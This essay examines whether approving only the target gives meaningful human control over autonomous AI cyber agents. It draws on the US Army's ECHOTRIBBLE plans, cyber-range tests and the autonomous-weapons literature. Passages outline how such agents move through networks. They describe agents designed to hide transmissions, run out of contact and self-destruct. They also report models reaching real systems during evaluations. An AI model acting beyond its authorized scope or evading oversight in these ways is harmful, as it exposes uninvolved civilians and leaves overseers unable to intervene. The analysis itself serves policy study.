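# Is choosing the target enough? Meaningful human control over autonomous cyber agents

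## How an autonomous cyber agent attacks, and what people decide

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of a network intrusion without a person approving each one. Most consist of a large language model connected to the tools that human hackers use. The model issues a command, uses the output to choose the next one, and continues until it reaches the goal a person set. Governments want such agents partly because skilled operators are scarce. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine grew cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, once the attackers had used up their initial technical resources.

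A person still has to launch the agent. Under target-only authorization, a commander or official (the authorizer) approves an operation against a named target, and the agent decides everything that follows. The standard for judging this arrangement, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Since the early 2010s, diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued that people must keep more than nominal control over such a weapon's use of force. They mostly had drones, missiles and gun turrets in mind.

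In an invented wartime case, an officer authorizes an agent to attack the server that an enemy army uses to schedule its trains, including those that carry troops and ammunition. The server is in a commercial data centre, where a hospital keeps its patient records on another system. One company administers both systems and stores their data on the same equipment. In the order, the officer identifies the rail server and tells the agent to "neutralize" it, but writes nothing about the hospital, the company or the agent's route to the server.

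### The phases of an intrusion

The agent starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines, services and accounts a network has and where they are weak. Some of this can be done without touching the victim's systems, because public registers, job advertisements and leaked passwords reveal a good deal. The rest requires probing machines directly, which a watchful defender may notice. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk of detection to accept and whose systems to probe. Suppose the rail server accepts no connections from the open internet but does accept them from the management console of the company that administers it, and the company's technicians log in to that console from home. In a human team, an analyst would report this, and the team leader, perhaps with a lawyer, would consider whether a civilian technician's laptop is an acceptable way in. Under target-only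 authorization, the agent makes that decision itself and need not tell anyone.

Exploitation means using a weakness to gain access to a system. The weakness may be a flaw the owner hasn't patched, a flaw no defender knows about (a "zero-day"), or a stolen password. A zero-day loses most of its value once a victim notices it, so human operators will usually ask a superior before using one. Some exploits occasionally crash the machine they enter, which matters far more on equipment a hospital depends on than on a spare laptop. A human operator who knows this can choose a slower, safer way in or ask a superior. An agent may also choose the safer way, but the officer has no part in that decision.

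From the first machine, the intruder moves to others, often using credentials found along the way. This lateral movement may touch many systems that are not the target. The technician's laptop leads to the management console, which holds keys to every customer's machines, including the hospital's. At each hop, the intruder chooses which machines to cross, whether to leave a hidden way back in, and whether to switch off security software that might raise an alarm. Human teams commonly work from a list of systems they are allowed to touch, and an operator who finds something unexpected can stop and ask. With target-only authorization, the officer approves only the target, and the agent decides how to reach it.

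The last stage is the effect, which is what the operation does to the target. The agent could halt the scheduling program for a day, corrupt the timetable so that trains arrive at the wrong yards, or erase the disks. It could also lock the shared storage equipment, which might be the quickest method but would also cut off access to the hospital's records. In a human-run operation, the commander normally approves the target and the kind of effect, and often its timing. Here the officer wrote "neutralize", so the agent decides which effect that means.

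Real intrusions return to earlier phases, because the intruder has to repeat reconnaissance after each move to another machine in the network. The intruder therefore discovers much of what matters (the console, the shared storage) only after the launch. In a human team, the people who learn these things can change their minds. Just Security attributes the rarity of serious escalation between rival states partly to the fact that human operators were in charge and governments could pause, redirect or abort.

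### Purposes, and degrees of human involvement

The first three phases look much alike whatever the operation is for. Some operations collect information and leave the systems running. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security-clearance files of millions of people. Others prepare access: the intruder leaves a hidden way back in, for a crisis that may never come. A damaging operation alters data, or disables or destroys a system. (Which of these count in law as an "attack" is a separate matter.)

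An intruder on the rail server could do any of these things, and a defender who found the intruder could not easily tell which one to expect. An intruder who can read the timetable may need only one more command to wipe it. When people run the operation, a commander can approve reading the timetable but not wiping it, because a human operator types the commands and can stop between the two. An agent with approval for "the target" has no such stopping point unless somebody builds one in.

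Engineers and soldiers describe a person's involvement by their place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in.

The labels fit single decisions better than whole systems. An officer who authorizes only the target is in the loop for that choice, and on the loop or out of it for everything else, depending on whether anyone is watching the agent and whether an order to stop can reach it. The need for secrecy favors keeping the officer out of the loop, because the defender could detect any message the agent sends home. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small AI models or their supporting software that sit on a compromised machine and make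 tactical decisions without outside guidance. An agent on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, could hardly ask permission even if its designers wanted it to.

### What agents can do in late 2026

For most of the past decade the question was hypothetical, because no machine could complete a realistic intrusion alone. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues trace the progress from a US government contest in 2016. Programs in that contest found, patched and exploited software flaws without help, but only for file formats and types of flaw that the organizers had set in advance. By 2024 an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known flaws when researchers gave it their descriptions, but it did poorly on flaws that nobody had described. Progress sped up in 2025. Irregular, an AI security firm,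 found that leading models' success rate on expert-level offensive challenges rose from near zero in the middle of the year to 60% by late autumn. A Chinese state-sponsored group also ran most of an espionage campaign through Anthropic's Claude that year.

Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, accept that agents can reproduce whole breaches, from the first exploitation through installing malware and lateral movement to the theft of data, but they judged that current agents fall short of what real operations require. Newer tests have made much of that judgement out of date. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that testers build for a model to attack. In April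 the institute had reported the first model to complete an easier range, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no deliberate route in. The two OpenAI models found their own paths and solved it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the harder ranges, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

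A range is still a simulation, and the institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The missing safeguards matter less here than they would for public use, since an army that wants an offensive agent would also want them off. Models have also reached real systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Martin adds that observers had not yet seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of software patches. Agents can clearly carry out the phases described above on their own, but there is little public evidence of how they perform in a deliberate military operation against a defended network.

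### ECHOTRIBBLE

Governments have begun to plan for such operations. In its national cyber strategy of March 2026, the White House promised to adopt "agentic AI in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". The most specific public evidence of what that could mean came in October. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents that US Army Cyber Command, which conducts the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, had circulated to potential contractors. The command's programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, is for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Officials told vendors in a question-and-answer document that the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and that neutralizing could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily,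 deleting the threat from the target".

Much of the programme is public. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026) gives its official name as the Agentic C2 Framework Tool ("C2" is military shorthand for command and control). In July the Army posted an open notice asking companies for white papers. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the competition through the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, the Georgia nonprofit that runs it with the command's technology centre. Companies sent in 65 papers, five presented, and on 8 October the assessors chose one bidder, which the Center does not name. Slides from a vendors' event in June scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. That looks optimistic for a company that had no contract in October. According to *Documents Reveal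 Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026), it was unclear whether the Army had obtained any working tool.

In an example from the June slides, someone loads the software onto a laptop, where it identifies "other potential targets" on the same network and makes copies of itself adapted to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Biddle compares the design to a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The agents are meant to report back as little as possible, disguise any transmissions they cannot avoid, and destroy themselves when they have finished, ideally before the victim notices.

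Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) includes only a few short quotations about human control. The Army will be able to give the agents "predefined triggers" that determine what and where to attack. It also wants software that needs only "minimal human oversight" and shows "Self-Directed Behavior". If a trigger names one particular server, this is close to target-only authorization. If a trigger describes a kind of machine or a pattern of activity, the agent picks the individual target and the human decides even less. The references to "identifying" targets and to "other potential targets" allow for that second reading. It is unclear from the quotations who sets the triggers, whether a person must confirm before the agent disables anything, or whether anyone could call an agent back once it has stopped communicating. Army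 Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent inadvertent damage.

The command's leaders said more about their other agents. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told an Army conference on 12 October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Soldiers watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Every team of agents checks in daily with a human team. Eubank also said that an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, which explains the appeal of loosening supervision.

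Eubank plans to loosen the limits on the command's agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) covers the same appearance and describes Task Force Lexington, a unit the command set up in April to build agents for particular jobs. One of those jobs is exploitation analyst, the person on a human team who works out how to get into a network and move through it. The agents train in an isolated test environment and then work in the Army's own network. Eubank said that none "have strayed to this point" and that the command treats each agent like a novice human operator, with tight limits that it will "incrementally reduce" over time.

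These statements are consistent with the ECHOTRIBBLE documents. Eubank was describing present practice, largely on networks that the Army owns, while the documents specify a future tool for use on other people's networks. His assurance does not extend to that tool. Supervisors can check an agent's work daily on a friendly network, where it does not need to hide. An agent that keeps radio silence inside an enemy's network gives them little to check, and at the speed of the Zero Energy runs, it could begin and finish an intrusion between daily check-ins.

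### The question

Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company and formerly worked in cybersecurity for the US government, told Biddle, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He imagined an agent going through an American water utility because the adversary had staged its own operation there, and disabling the utility on the way. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US military, doubted that current AI has the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize a bad idea.

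The officer in the rail case chose the server, a military target, and that is perhaps the most important decision in the operation. The agent will choose the technician, the exploit and the machines it crosses, and will decide what "neutralize" means, possibly within an afternoon and out of contact. If a person authorizes the target and an autonomous cyber agent decides everything from the first probe to the final effect, is the operation under meaningful human control?

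## What "meaningful human control" requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a disagreement over British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data was "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system could apply the laws of war. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British campaign group Article 36, pointed out the inconsistency and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over "individual attacks".

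Article 36 set three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need information about the target area, the reason for suggesting this particular object, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of an attack in that setting. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. The group expected that somebody would always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, but judged that this alone was "clearly not sufficient human control". The officer in the rail case has taken a positive action but lacks most of the required information, because the officer knows why the server matters but nothing about the hospital next to it.

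The term soon reached Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, opened talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) credit the term's "constructive ambiguity" with helping it spread, because it let governments with opposed positions discuss the same thing. In 2019 the treaty's members agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on lethal force, but they did not agree on what control that requires.

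Governments have since changed the wording. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". Moyes (2022) reported in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* that British policy rejects systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Geneva group's 2025 draft uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, suspects that some states found the older phrase too political. The substance remains, since the draft requires a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it.

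### What the person must know and do

Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of war, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote the fullest early account as a briefing for the diplomats. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises that they expected most people to share. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding why, has no real control. By "machine" they meant software agents as well as robots, so their account extends to cyber agents with little change.

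They named four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from another system or process instead of a person, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An agent that halted itself when it encountered hospital records might therefore meet their requirements, even if it could not contact its operators.

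Roff and Moyes are stricter about who decides, and require control at the tactical level, the lowest level of command at which somebody must make a legal judgement. This is because the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol places the duty to protect civilians on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A general's order to disrupt the enemy's railways cannot replace a judgement about one server, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. An officer who names a single server is close to the right level. But Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has settled in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins, and they warn that autonomy could broaden the meaning of "attack" until a commander's decision covers events the commander knows almost nothing about. If disabling the administration company's security software is an attack in its own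 right, the officer authorized only the last of several attacks.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a less demanding account. It began with the weapons that soldiers already use. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre assume that this pilot has meaningful control and that any usable definition must allow for it. Their definition has three components. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Designers and commanders have tested the weapon and trained its operators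 well enough for effective control.

That list doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon after launch, so target-only authorization could satisfy it. But besides the target itself, the officer would need to know what shares equipment with the rail server and roughly what the agent does when it meets a shared system. Testing would also have to cover not just whether the agent can break in, which a cyber range shows, but whether it stays within its orders on a network its testers have never seen.

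Horowitz and Scharre also distinguish two views of the standard's purpose. Some people treat it as a means of complying with the existing laws of war. Others treat it as an additional rule, so that a weapon that complied perfectly with those laws could still be unlawful because it lacked human control. The difference would matter a great deal if cyber agents became very reliable, because someone who cares only about compliance would then have little left to object to. CNAS (2015) did not take a side when it addressed the Geneva talks. It presented the components as a description of how people control existing weapons and left open whether the concept was useful or necessary.

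### Reasons, roles and levels

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) tries to explain what makes control meaningful by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of free will. On that theory, people have the control that moral responsibility requires when their action comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake on seeing a child has this kind of control over the car, while a driver having a seizure does not.

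Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turned the theory into two conditions for machines. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understood what was morally at stake. They concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because the weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield.

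Neither condition depends on a person approving each step, so a machine that nobody is watching could in principle meet both. Having a supervisor who clicks "yes" without reading satisfies neither. The rail case fails each condition in a different way. The officer wants to stop troop trains and presumably does not want to cut a hospital off from its records. An order consisting of a server's name and "neutralize" conveys only the first of these reasons, so an agent that locks the shared storage follows the order but goes against the second. Tracing fails because, although the officer understands the purpose of the operation and the developer understands the agent, perhaps nobody understands both well enough to have seen the harm coming.

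The conclusion about tracking needs some revision for language models. Unlike any missile in 2018, an agent built on a language model can read a sentence about hospitals, recognize patient records when it finds them, and change its plan. The army that deploys the agent would have to demonstrate that it will do so every time, including when the quickest route runs through those records.

Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, start instead from the jobs that people have to do. They find three:

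- As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or causing excessive harm.
- As an "accountability attractor", a person is placed so that criminal responsibility can attach to somebody if the weapon breaks the law.
- As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because a machine is not a moral agent.

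A person who chooses the rail server as the target does part of the moral agent's job. Once the cyber agent is out of contact, that person can no longer act as the fail-safe, and nothing else does unless the designers have built in a substitute.

How much control these jobs take varies with the weapon, so Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single formula. They use a scale of five levels. At the first and strictest, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a person must approve. At the fourth, a program selects and attacks, but a person can veto. At the fifth, a program does everything, following goals that people set at launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the two strictest levels by default and rule out the loosest for all weapons. States could agree on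 exceptions to the default according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, a system that only shoots down incoming shells could run under a human veto. Capabilities that make behaviour harder to predict, such as waiting for long periods or making decisions in ways learned from data, count towards stricter control.

Target-only authorization is hard to place on this scale because a person selects the target, as at the strictest level, but everything after launch resembles the loosest. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves stays under full human control, because the mission is so precise ("Destroy that specific line of enemy tanks") that the choice of targets belongs to the person who fired. The British Brimstone missile, by contrast, had a mode in which it searched a designated box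 and itself chose anything that matched a target. The Royal Air Force had its Brimstones modified for Afghanistan so that a person could pick the target with a laser. A cyber agent with orders for one named server resembles the salvo in its final target, but is much more like the Brimstone in how it chooses laptops, consoles and credentials along the way. Even when people have chosen the targets in advance, Amoroso and Tamburrini want somebody to confirm just before the attack that nothing has changed.

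Armies do not leave all of this to one person. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) shifts the focus from definitions to military operations, where control is spread among the many people involved in targeting. Analysts find the target, planners match a weapon to it, lawyers review the plan, and the person who releases the weapon may contribute rather little. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, also includes the developers, who set the limits of a system's behaviour years before anyone uses it.

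With this kind of control, an authorizer could sign a short order in good conscience if other people had done the rest of the work, as they usually have for an air strike. An autonomous cyber agent takes over much of that work and does it after the legal review has ended. Control that used to be spread across a team then falls mostly to the developers and the authorizer.

### The case for control set in advance

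Wood thinks much of this literature sets too strict a standard for human control. Wood's argument concerns "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. It is the best available defence of target-only authorization, although Wood's main examples are tanks and grenades.

It starts from the premise that control does not have to continue after launch. Armies lay anti-tank mines, fire long-range artillery and launch missiles that need no further guidance, and few people think nobody controlled those weapons. A standard that required live supervision of every attack would also forbid many anti-missile defences that armies already use, and Wood calls it a "ban in disguise". This seems right, but the length of the interval after launch still matters. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who reads the wind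 and shoots in a lull, with a novice who shoots and hopes. The expert's control comes from knowledge, and it weakens as more time passes between the decision and its consequences and more can intervene. Unlike an arrow, a cyber agent spends that time choosing what to do next.

Wood's second premise is that people can limit in advance what a machine will do. They can restrict its range, payload and running time, choose where and when it operates, and set the conditions an object must meet before the machine attacks it. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer. A commander can prevent most of the bad outcomes by keeping it away from farmland and building sites, or by using it at night when the farmers are at home, even though the weapon still cannot tell the two vehicles apart.

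Such limits are harder to set in a network. A drone with a range of five miles will not hit a city fifty miles away, but no such distance separates the hospital's records from the rail timetable. To put the hospital off limits, the officer must know that it is there, but the agent discovers it only after launch, when it is too late for the officer to add it to the limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini call control by prior limits "boxed autonomy", and accept it only if the limits on space and time are so tight that the targeting decisions still trace reliably to people. Wood is closer to them than the dispute suggests, since he writes in a footnote to the same article that responsible use "will demand narrow geographical and temporal limits". The two sides differ mainly on whether human control requires anything beyond such limits.

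On this view, control also depends on the user's competence. Someone who understands a machine's limits and sets it up accordingly makes it an extension of their own will. Wood contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones. The main example of the second kind is software that recommends targets to officers who have stopped thinking for themselves. A person who merely approves a computer's suggestions may therefore have less control than one who plans carefully and then lets the system run on its own.

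That distinction counts against the rail order. An officer who specifies a one-day halt to the scheduling program uses the agent to carry out a decision, but one who writes only "neutralize" leaves part of the decision to the agent. Wood also excludes systems that can learn in the field, because their users could not know what they were launching. A language-model agent does not normally retrain itself during an operation, but it does read what it finds, keep notes and revise its plans. If that counts as learning, Wood's argument does not cover such agents. Even if it does not, the same worry applies, because the officer cannot predict which plan the agent will be following by the third hour.

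Finally, Wood holds that a bad outcome does not prove a loss of control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters controls the grenade, even if a civilian turns out to be inside. Someone who fires blindly into the air also controls the gun, but is grossly negligent. The user therefore remains responsible for whatever follows, so there is no responsibility gap.

This premise preserves responsibility by setting a very low bar for control. If the blind shooter has meaningful control, then so does any officer who launches any agent at anything, and the standard no longer separates careful operations from reckless ones. That distinction would have to come from the law on negligence and precautions. Amoroso and Tamburrini also doubt that responsibility is so secure. They cite the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that a commander controls an outcome if some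 order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. To claim such control, a commander must be confident that the real situation resembles the one in the plan. When it does not, the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have known, and international criminal law generally punishes only those who acted with intent or knowledge.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a form of advance control modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for a machine that will act too fast, or too far out of contact, for anyone to supervise. It would describe the system and the conditions it can work in, the missions and limits the commander authorizes, the commander's goals and tolerance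 for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the machine must keep. Rules for counter-cyber operations are among Devitt's less controversial examples. Before signing, the commander would go through slowed-down simulations with lawyers and engineers, to give full attention at least once to choices the machine will make in milliseconds.

Devitt acknowledges the weakness of using advance care directives as a model. Researchers have found little connection between the directives and the outcomes that matter to patients, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and in ways the forms don't cover. Conditions in a defended network are probably no easier to plan for. Devitt answers that people can limit a machine's functions, and that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. This is more convincing for a torpedo than for a language-model agent, which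 has to interpret its instructions. An agent told to "avoid civilian systems" would have to decide whether a commercial company's console that serves both an army and a hospital is a civilian system.

Devitt also says that a commander who signs after receiving only part of the relevant information, like a patient whose doctors left out the risks, has not decided freely enough to be responsible for the decision. Authorizing only the target amounts to filling in one line of a directive and leaving the rest blank.

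### Two orders against the same server

Suppose the officer in the rail case writes a different order. Analysts have already mapped the data centre, so the officer knows about the hospital and the shared storage. The order names the same server. The agent must stop the scheduling program for 24 hours without damaging anything. It may cross only the machines listed in the order, and it may not write to the storage equipment. It must shut down after six hours, or as soon as it encounters anything not on the list. Testers have run the agent many times against a copy of the network. Nobody supervises it after launch.

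In both versions, a person made one decision about one target and then left the agent to run. Horowitz and Scharre's three components are missing from the original order and largely present in the revised one. Wood would presumably call the original order negligent and the revised one a clear extension of the officer's will. Roff and Moyes could accept the automatic shutdown as timely intervention. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven would ask how the agent behaves when the map is wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably still want a person to confirm the attack before the program stops, though the limits are now tight enough that their exception could apply.

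The two orders differ in how much the authorizer knows and what limits accompany the target's name. The second is not, strictly speaking, target-only authorization, because the officer has also approved an effect, a route and a time limit. People who would accept a single human decision would do so because it covers far more than the target.

### A vague term and three tests

Some critics think the concept is too vague to guide anybody. Ekelhof complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a definition it would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Trabucco objects to each of Article 36's three requirements: the laws of war already oblige commanders to gather information about an attack, requiring a positive human action removes the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and accountability comes after the event, so it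 cannot affect how the machine behaves. The law does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons and their users comply with the law.

The complaint about information is correct, but it does not support target-only authorization. If the law already requires an officer to know what an attack is likely to do, an officer who does not know fails that duty, whether or not it is called meaningful human control. The point about speed applies to approving every shot, and much less to writing a careful order the day before. Roff and Moyes count accountability as an element of control because people who expect to answer for a result tend to prepare differently. The concept is still vague, though. None of these accounts specifies how much information is enough, and Roff and Moyes admit that where to draw the line is a political choice. Some researchers have proposed a numerical score for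 control, but somebody would still have to choose the pass mark.

The accounts still agree on enough of the requirements to build tests from. Nearly all of them require the person to have some idea beforehand of what the machine will do. Roff and Moyes call for predictable technology, Horowitz and Scharre for testing, Wood for a user who can "reasonably foresee" the outcomes, and the Geneva draft for predictable effects. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes to judge a weapon by time, geography and discernment, and limits on the first two largely serve to keep its behaviour foreseeable. The test of **predictability** is whether the authorizer could tell, when approving the operation, which systems the agent was likely to touch and what it was likely to do to them.

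Most of the accounts also reserve certain judgements for people. Choosing the target settles whether it is a military objective, but not whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the advantage gained, because that depends on the route and the effect, which the agent picks. Article 36 argued in 2013 that no formula can determine when harm is excessive and that deciding this takes a moral judgement. Tracking and the role of moral agent amount to much the same requirement. The test of **proportionality** is whether a person made that judgement with the facts needed to make it.

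The third test is **accountability**. It is met when some identifiable person understood enough, and had enough power over the result, to be fairly held responsible for it. This test follows from the standard's purpose. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the standard as specifying the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. Tracing serves the same purpose, as does Amoroso and Tamburrini's "accountability attractor". Even Wood, who asks for the least control, insists that responsibility stays with the user.

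The power to intervene during an operation works better as a remedy than as a separate test, because the accounts disagree on whether control requires it. If the authorizer could not foresee what the agent would find, a person who can stop the agent partway through may still be able to weigh the harm and take responsibility for it.

Failing the predictability test makes the other two much harder to pass, because people can't weigh a harm they didn't expect, and blaming them for it is often unfair. But a case can also pass one test and fail another. An agent might predictably lock shared storage every time it runs, even though nobody has considered how that would affect a hospital that relies on the storage. A commander who launches an agent without knowing or caring what it will do fails the first two tests, but may be easy to hold accountable for launching it that way.

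## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and its exemption for cyber

The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to test how such weapons behave, have lawyers review them and, for some, get senior officials' approval. These duties bear directly on predictability, proportionality and accountability, but they do not apply to autonomous cyber agents because a clause near the beginning of the directive exempts cyber.

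### What the directive requires

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". It still counts as autonomous if somebody is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track objects, rank the chosen targets, time its own shots and steer itself at the end of its flight, as long as a person decides what it should hit. A homing missile that finds its target after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if crews fire it in a way that makes the chosen target probably the only one its seeker will detect.

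The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as one, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

The design of both classes must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The services must test them under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The people who authorize its use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

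Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, once before formal development and again before the services put them into use. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Among other things, they verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for "risks to non-targets". In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need.

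Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, or autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

### The missing human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and commentators often say it does. Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS account of control, ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when it revised the directive. He told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The senior review would have little purpose if policy already ruled out weapons that select their own targets.

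"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a looser standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that it means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility lets the standard cover both a rifle sight and a missile defense system, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

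The primer describes the directive's semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, its supervised autonomous weapons as having a human on the loop, and the rest as having a human out of the loop. On that reading, a fire-and-forget missile has a human in the loop because a person chose its target. So does a cyber agent under target-only authorization, even if it then runs for six hours without contact. A general could therefore promise a human in the loop and mean only that a person chose the target, though Lieutenant General Eubank evidently meant more when he used the phrase about Army Cyber Command's present agents.

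### The cyber clause

The directive's list of exclusions begins with "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and also includes mines, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The newer wording drops the condition that the systems be for cyberspace operations, so it may exclude slightly more.

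Neither version gives a reason for exempting cyber. Both cover force that is non-lethal or non-kinetic, and the 2012 version named "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, so the drafters can't have thought that only explosive force mattered. The directive therefore covers an autonomous jammer that blinds a radar but not an autonomous program that wipes the radar's computer.

The best available explanation is bureaucratic. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the 2012 directive, writes that the group expected any policy on autonomy to be hard to get through the Pentagon. It also expected that including cyber would involve so many more offices that there might be no policy at all. The group did not consider autonomous cyberweapons unimportant. This is one participant's recollection, not an official justification, but it is plausible. The White House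 had also issued its own secret rules for cyber operations a month before the directive.

The cyber exemption was a reasonable compromise in 2012, when no program could plan an intrusion by itself. It was harder to defend by 2023, though agents were still weak. The directive's revision that year left the exemption in place, and Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change".

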